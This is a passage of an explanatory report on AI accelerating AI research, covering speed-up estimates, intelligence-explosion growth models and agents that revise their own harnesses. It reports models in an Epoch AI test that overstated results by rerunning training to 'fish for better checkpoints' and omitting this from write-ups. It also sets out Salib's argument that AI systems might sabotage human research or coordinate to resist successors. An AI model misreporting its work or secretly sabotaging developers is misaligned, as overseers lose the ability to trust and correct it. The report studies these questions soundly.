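Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept this concern about hard questions, but note that some safety questions have measurable answers. Researchers can already use public tests for deception and jailbreaks to check whether a repair works, without relying on a reviewer's opinion. The ten improvements support this view for small models and known problems. But agents can't work towards a test that nobody has written, and some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days. The three researchers therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

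The answer depends on how much of the danger lies in questions that researchers can measure. If most of it lies elsewhere, agents will speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, acknowledges many ways automation could fail but still favours trying extremely hard to make it work.

### What would count as exempt safety work?

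Some proposed limits, such as a waiting period before a new model may do capabilities research, would exempt safety research. They would need a definition of safety research that companies can't easily stretch and that outsiders can check.

The stated purpose of research is not enough to show that it won't speed up capabilities. Ren and colleagues observe that people often treat research as safety work because a safety team did it. Judged by its purpose, learning from human feedback would have counted as safety work in 2017, and arguably still in 2022, when it was making a commercial product much more useful.

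A better definition would set a maximum capability gain. Suppose the limit is two points on a broad set of tests, and a company trains a model to be less deceptive. If its coding score also rises by eight points, the company could study and publish the safety result but could not use the new model for capabilities research. The tests would have to cover more than the three areas that Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked, and measure gains as well as losses.

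The definition would also have to cover how the results are used. Experiments on Atari games could not have shown how much human feedback would improve chatbots five years later. A company should therefore need a new review before it uses an exempt method in a larger model. The same applies to any data, tests or research agents it develops under the exemption.

Work on misuse classifiers and protection against theft could be approved by default, while new training methods and tests of research skill would need individual review. Reviewers would have to see what the company's AI agents are doing with its computers. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and these evaluators could carry out the reviews.

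The hardest part is choosing how much capability gain to allow. If the limit is too high, companies can do capabilities research and call it safety research. A limit of zero rules out learning from human feedback and probably many other ways of making models follow instructions, because a model that follows instructions better is also more capable in practice.

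## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most thorough public estimate comes from METR, which concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Other figures range from 1.4 times to more than 50 times because they measure different things: the amount of code AI writes, each engineer's output, staff's own estimates of their speed-up, the rise in benchmark scores, and models' performance on research tasks in controlled tests.

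### Why speeding up one task has a limited effect

Suppose a research project at an AI company takes 20 days, half of them spent writing code. A coding agent then makes the coding ten times faster.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 days | 1 day |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 4 days | 4 days |
| Waiting for training runs to finish | 6 days | 6 days |
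| Total | 20 days | 11 days |

The whole project takes 11 days instead of 20, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other work would still take ten days, so the project could be at most twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if a task makes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

The formula assumes the rest of the work stays the same, which is rarely true. If researchers need two extra days to check the agent's code, the project takes 13 days and the speed-up falls to about 1.5. If the agent also halves the time spent choosing and interpreting experiments, the project takes nine days and the speed-up rises to 2.2. Researchers may also use the time they save to run experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

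To apply the formula to a real company, someone has to list the tasks in AI research and work out how far AI automates each one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has made a first attempt. It divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how automated each task is from 0 to 5. The ratings are its staff's judgement. The overall speed-up would also depend on how long each task takes.

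### Code volume and staff estimates

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. According to the news site Infobae (2026), Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

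Anthropic may not have calculated the two multiples the same way. But if code volume tracked research progress, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster in a single quarter, and none of the other evidence suggests that. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, since it can rise from 80% to 90% without anyone working faster.

Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of work.

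Staff surveys are meant to correct for this by asking people to compare the same projects with and without AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

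### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

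The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another possible explanation it gives is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the models' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

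The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could instead suggest that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

Allowing for these doubts, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks real-world ability.

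METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon.

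Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so the 80% figure is especially hard to check. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

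Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

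Anthropic's public estimate was lower than METR's. In a public report in August, it described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

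### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each adds one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still adds one, better methods have to add three to double the total to four, so researchers have to improve their methods three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

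Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so if computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the work. A company would need four times as much work to find methods twice as fast, and nine times as much to find them three times as fast. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten.

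Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. The match is weak evidence for either number because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. For example, if researchers' work had three times the weight of computing power, finding methods three times as fast would take only about 4.3 times as much work, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. The match does show that a large speed-up for staff is compatible with a much smaller one for the company as a whole. Whether faster research will speed up later research is a separate question.

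### Controlled tests of research skills

Controlled tests measure what models can do on particular research tasks. The highest figure comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test measures how well Claude pursues a goal that someone else has set and can easily score.

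Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. From real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

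This does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researchers had made a poor choice. The judge might also favour reasoning that resembles its own. The test is more useful for comparing models, and it suggests that newer ones are better at choosing a next step.

Claude is also starting to direct some of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

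Two outside studies tested AI on whole research projects, and the results were much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. The test used Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced the method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no access to the internet.

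On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains that did not come from the method itself. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky result would look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People would therefore have to check all such work carefully, which reduces the time it saves.

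Newer models also fell short, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect later models to do better, since recent ones already score far higher than models would have a year ago.

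Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this kind of weakness because they use narrow tasks with easily verified results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they test parts of research that a speed test leaves out.

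### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

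In August the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The rise coincided with both wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an increase in available computing power, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. Researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks.

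OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier* (2026), separates inputs, such as how much staff use agents, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on a capability index. The distinction is useful because heavy use is easily mistaken for progress. For example, OpenAI has reported that Codex produces 99.8% of the text that AI generates within the company each week, but this figure doesn't measure how much, if at all, Codex speeds up research.

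### Which findings conflict?

METR's and Epoch AI's results are compatible because METR studied a company in which people choose the ideas and AI does much of the work, while Epoch AI tested models working alone. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself, as one would expect from Epoch AI's test.

Epoch AI's agents faced a much higher human standard than the Claude agents that easily beat two researchers in the safety project by Wen and colleagues. Those researchers had only tuned existing methods, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a new method that was good enough to publish. This difference helps explain why the two results seem to conflict.

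The evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Claude is getting better at choosing a next step, yet agents still make poor decisions over whole projects. Both can be true because errors accumulate. An agent that makes the right choice 95% of the time will complete a project that needs 20 right choices in a row only about 36% of the time. Real projects can recover when someone notices the mistake, which may be why agents do better with people than alone.

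METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4 conflict because they are different estimates of how much progress on the same kind of index has sped up. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research may also conflict with METR's finding about autonomous work. Both can be true only if people closely supervise the research Claude leads or if most of that research is outside the most important parts of training.

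Some critics doubt that the acceleration is significant. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Bentley University mathematician Noah Giansiracusa responded to Anthropic's June figures by saying that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology, not "a great leap". Georgia Institute of Technology computer scientist Mark Riedl accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to make its technology sound powerful.

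Giansiracusa is right that code volume cannot show a great leap. METR's later estimate is harder to dismiss, because it relies on benchmark scores and comes from an organisation that Anthropic does not pay. The estimate would be more convincing if Anthropic had let METR publish the rest of the evidence.

Benchmark scores could rise twice as fast without models' usefulness doing the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that top its capability index.

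Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is also getting harder to measure as models improve. Many of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are close to saturation, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. Without harder tests, the index will eventually stop showing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

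## Would self-improvement keep accelerating or level off?

If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at one company, the pace could double again, hold steady or fall back. The outcome depends on whether AI models get better at research faster than research gets harder. Economists ask the same question about farming, drug development and computer chips, and people debating AI use their growth model.

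The usual version of this question is about a feedback loop in software alone. It assumes that AI does all the research, the company gets no new chips, and progress comes from software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power.

### The growth model

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for efficiency to double once. The time between doublings can be derived from *r* in four steps.

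1. Efficiency doubles once for every 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so the total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) each time.
2. If the total grows by the same factor each time, so does the amount added to it. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before.
3. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much work a month.
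4. Dividing the extra work by the extra researchers gives 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1). Each doubling takes that many times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Sixth doubling | All six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2 months | 36 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 72 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 384 months | 756 months |

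Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At *r* = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software reaches computational and physical limits, so the practical question is how much progress happens before then.

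### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the number of staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

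Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson brought *r* to wide attention in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where they argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden followed with a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated *r* for chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it for several branches of AI. The first three columns below come from Tadepalli's comparison of their results, and the last is calculated from the formula.

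| Study | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | None | 1–4 | 59–100% |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
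| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. The studies are also less independent than they appear in the table. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that, like Eth and Davidson's paper, it relies heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

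Nobody has measured *r* under the conditions the model describes, where AI does all the research. Most estimates use training efficiency, the computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. Tadepalli measures this running efficiency more directly, though from a small set of public models over a short period.

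The historical data also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the added chips, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure the number of researchers by how many people published papers in a field, so their result depends on where they draw the field's boundaries.

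Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get an *r* of about 1.4. They calculate that after full automation the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if the first doubling took 4.5 months. They use an estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, which seems high because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. With the same *r*, the simpler formula above gives about 23 months.

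In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate what it would take for acceleration to sustain itself today, while people still do much of the research. They calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of the required amount. They call this a rough calculation because it relies on AI companies' reports of how much faster their engineers work, but they also see signs that the 9% figure is rising.

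### Can AI labour replace computing power?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments and other development work. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers. But chips used to run those researchers would be unavailable for their experiments.

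Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and gets ten times as many AI researchers. Research goes no faster if every advance takes a fixed number of experiments, but it could go much faster if the researchers can choose better experiments or work out some answers without running any.

If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only about 41%. Unless better software reduces the computing power that experiments need, progress accelerates only when *r* is above 2, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high.

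In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and computing power to estimate how easily one can replace the other in AI research. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient software would not solve the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

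The evidence is mixed. Researchers can already predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones, and AI might improve those predictions. But the value of some of the most important ideas becomes clear only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when companies train with a lot of computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. AI agents could stand in for the extra staff to keep costs down. Until a company publishes results from such an experiment, limited computing power is the strongest reason to doubt a rapid software explosion. This limit would probably slow progress without stopping it, because AI companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply grows about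 3.3-fold a year.

### Training time and harder problems

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the *r* = 2 example, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth takes two. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, progress would stop accelerating at the fifth. However, one run can include several improvements, and developers can keep improving a model after its main training. More efficient methods also shorten the training needed to reach a given ability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds could help.

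The model already accounts for problems getting harder, because *r* measures how much extra work each improvement takes. Assuming that *r* stays constant is risky. Developers have already found some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing an AI model's size against the amount of data.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process and then stalls. For example, if code already runs at 50% of the fastest possible speed, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Similarly, if two steps use equal computing power, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one but cannot improve the other, the total falls by half and then stops falling.

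*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the feedback loop could make software up to 100,000 times as efficient (about 17 doublings) before it reached an absolute ceiling. If the plateau is equally likely to come at any of these doublings, the average is about eight doublings, or roughly a 300-fold gain, so self-improvement could still change a great deal before it levels off.

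### Evaluators and research direction

Good evaluators matter more as other training data runs short. Internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, so developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers.

Without good evaluators, progress might accelerate in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms, but not at most other paid work. This would limit the economic effects more than the security risks, because a program can check whether an attack on software succeeded.

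People could also slow the process if they keep choosing the research directions. By Amdahl's law, if people still did 5% of the work at their present speed, research could never be more than 20 times as fast as it is now. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over more and more of the remaining work.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI is taking over research work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023, and each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. On these figures, the work left to people would shrink fast enough for self-improvement to keep accelerating.

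Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In 49% of them, both efficiency and the share of automated work grew fast enough for an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder, which may not be true of choosing a research direction. A senior researcher might decide in an hour to drop a project that would have wasted six months. Chen and colleagues point out that part of this skill is deciding what is worth testing, and no test measures that directly. People might therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI could do every long task they assigned.

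### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

Lambert combines several of these brakes into a forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential". In his account, an explosion requires a closed loop, a bigger improvement from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to break all three conditions. He calls this lossy self-improvement, because more of the work is repeated or wasted as companies use more agents and computing power.

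One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but a more accurate model is not always more useful. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and he considers this a very different skill from raising one score.

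Epoch AI's failed attempt to get models to invent a training method supports Lambert on this point. But he overstates what an explosion requires. A loop can waste a lot of effort and still accelerate as long as *r* stays above 1, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. Lambert does not estimate *r*.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by roughly equal steps each time effective computing power doubles. With a fixed number of chips, a straight line on that index would mean that software efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals, so *r* would be 1. Lambert could be right that progress is linear, and society would still face very fast change.

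### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

The other obstacles are practical, but an AI system might also have its own reasons not to build a successor. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable system could threaten the one that made it, just as it could threaten people.

First, a system cannot be sure of passing on its goals. Training often produces a goal that only resembles the intended one. Salib describes an AI system that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. When they later gave it more keys than it could use, it kept collecting them, because it had learned to value the keys as well. If such a system trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might learn a different goal and compete with it for resources.

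This premise applies only to systems with lasting goals that a successor could frustrate. A coding agent that only completes the task it is given loses nothing when a better model replaces it. A system could also avoid much of the risk by revising only its harness.

The second premise is the order in which Salib expects abilities to appear. AI would first recognise the danger, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn how to give a successor the right goals. Progress would therefore pause at roughly human level if the AI systems could decide. If controlling a successor were easier than building one, people would probably solve the problem soon too, which Salib considers good news.

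The order looks plausible so far. Models could explain the risk in 2024 and now do a good deal of AI research, while reliable control remains unsolved. But the pause has not followed, so being able to describe a danger is not enough to make a model avoid it. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a more capable model when researchers told it to, and Claude now leads part of Anthropic's research.

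Salib could reply that these models are tools without goals. He says that AI systems used as tools fall outside his argument, and that people might pursue self-improvement even if AI systems would not. These concessions greatly limit how far his argument applies to current development, because people are running it.

The third premise is that AI systems could cooperate to resist improvement. Salib suggests that they could show each other their code, and might sabotage human research by adding bugs or corrupting data. A developer that noticed a model refusing or sabotaging its work would probably retrain or replace it, which would favour models that cooperate. If the sabotage succeeded, AI systems would be secretly overruling their developers, which would itself be a loss of control. Neither companies nor governments can rely on AI resistance in place of a limit.

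### What each outcome means for a limit

If *r* stays well above 1, a limit has to be ready before the acceleration starts. In the *r* = 2 example, the sixth doubling takes about two months, so a two-month breach of the limit at that stage would allow as much progress as the first year. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears, because normal policymaking would be too slow.

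How strict the limit must be also depends on *r*. Suppose a rule allowed a company's AI research workforce to grow by only 50%, instead of 100%, each time efficiency doubled. At Tadepalli's estimate of *r* = 1.07, each doubling would take about 27% longer than the last, so progress would slow instead of accelerating slightly. At *r* = 2, each doubling would still take about 6% less time than the last, and keeping the pace steady would require limiting workforce growth to about 41% per doubling.

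If *r* is below 1, progress eventually slows by itself, and governments have more time to adjust the rules. But the move to full automation could bring a sudden jump. With *r* at 0.5 and a first doubling of only one month, software would become eight times as efficient in seven months, even though the sixth doubling would take almost three years. A temporary limit during that move could therefore be worthwhile even if an explosion is impossible.

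Waiting to find out which case applies would use up much of the available time. In the *r* = 2 example, the first sign of acceleration is that the second doubling takes 8.5 months instead of 12. That doubling would end about 20 months in, only 15 months before the end of the sixth doubling.

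## How do AI agents improve their own harnesses?

Revising a harness is the easiest kind of self-improvement to try because it needs no training run and works even on a model whose weights the user cannot see. People can also read changes to a harness much more easily than changes to weights.

### Why the harness matters

The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) compares results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58% of them with one harness and 82% with another. The researchers could not reproduce the 82% from that harness's public code, but the next-best harness reached 76%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved between 14% and 38%, depending on the harness.

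A simple fault in the harness can make a capable model fail. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) started with a 49-line harness that passed the full output of every command to the model. On a benchmark that involves searching a large collection of documents, one broad search could print tens of millions of characters. This was more than the model could take in, and it caused 65 tasks to end in an error. Once the harness shortened long outputs, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 57 of those 65 tasks.

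### The basic algorithm

Most systems that revise harnesses run some version of the same loop. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, use this one:

1. Run the agent with its present harness on a set of practice tasks, and have the evaluator mark each result as a pass or a fail.
2. Save the full record of each run, including the model's messages, its commands and their results, and group the failures by cause.
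3. Show the model these groups and ask it for several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one cause.
4. Run the agent with each edit on the practice tasks and on a set of check tasks whose records the model never sees.
5. Keep an edit if it raises at least one of the two scores and lowers neither.
6. Combine the edits that passed into the next harness, and start again.

Here is one cycle with invented numbers. The accounting company's coding agent has 40 practice tasks and 20 check tasks. It fails 22 of the practice tasks. In nine, it never saves the required file, in seven, it repeats a failing command until time runs out, and the other six have no common cause. The model proposes three edits.

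| Harness | Practice tasks passed | Check tasks passed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harness | 18 of 40 | 9 of 20 | |
| Create the required file early | 23 | 11 | Keep |
| Stop after 20 commands | 21 | 8 | Discard |
| Never repeat a failed command unchanged | 20 | 9 | Keep |
| Both kept edits together | 24 | 11 | Start the next cycle |

Stopping after 20 commands raised the total by two but broke a check task, perhaps one that needed 30 commands. Of the two kept edits, one gained five practice tasks on its own and the other gained two. Together they gained only six, because either edit alone fixed one of the tasks.

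Chance affects these decisions, since an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An edit that has no real effect still has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing the rule, because each of the two scores is about as likely to rise as to fall. *Self-Harness* ran every task twice to reduce this problem.

Real edits are similar to the invented ones. With MiniMax M2.5, the loop added an instruction to create the required file as early as possible and a warning, shown after 50 tool calls, for the model to stop repeating itself. In *BOXBOX* (2026), an agent that makes software run faster gained a rule that it must time the old and new versions alternately when a speed-up is small enough to be noise.

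### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer (Eric Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this type. It used a language model to improve other programs and could also take its own code as input. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a system that does well on test problems is not always good at improving itself. They avoided this mismatch by building a coding agent and testing it on coding, since rewriting its own harness is also a coding task.

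The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an agent built on a language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

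The archive matters because a change that lowers the score today may make a better change possible later. The system therefore favours agents with high scores but also those with few descendants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a closely related version, in which the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*s* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

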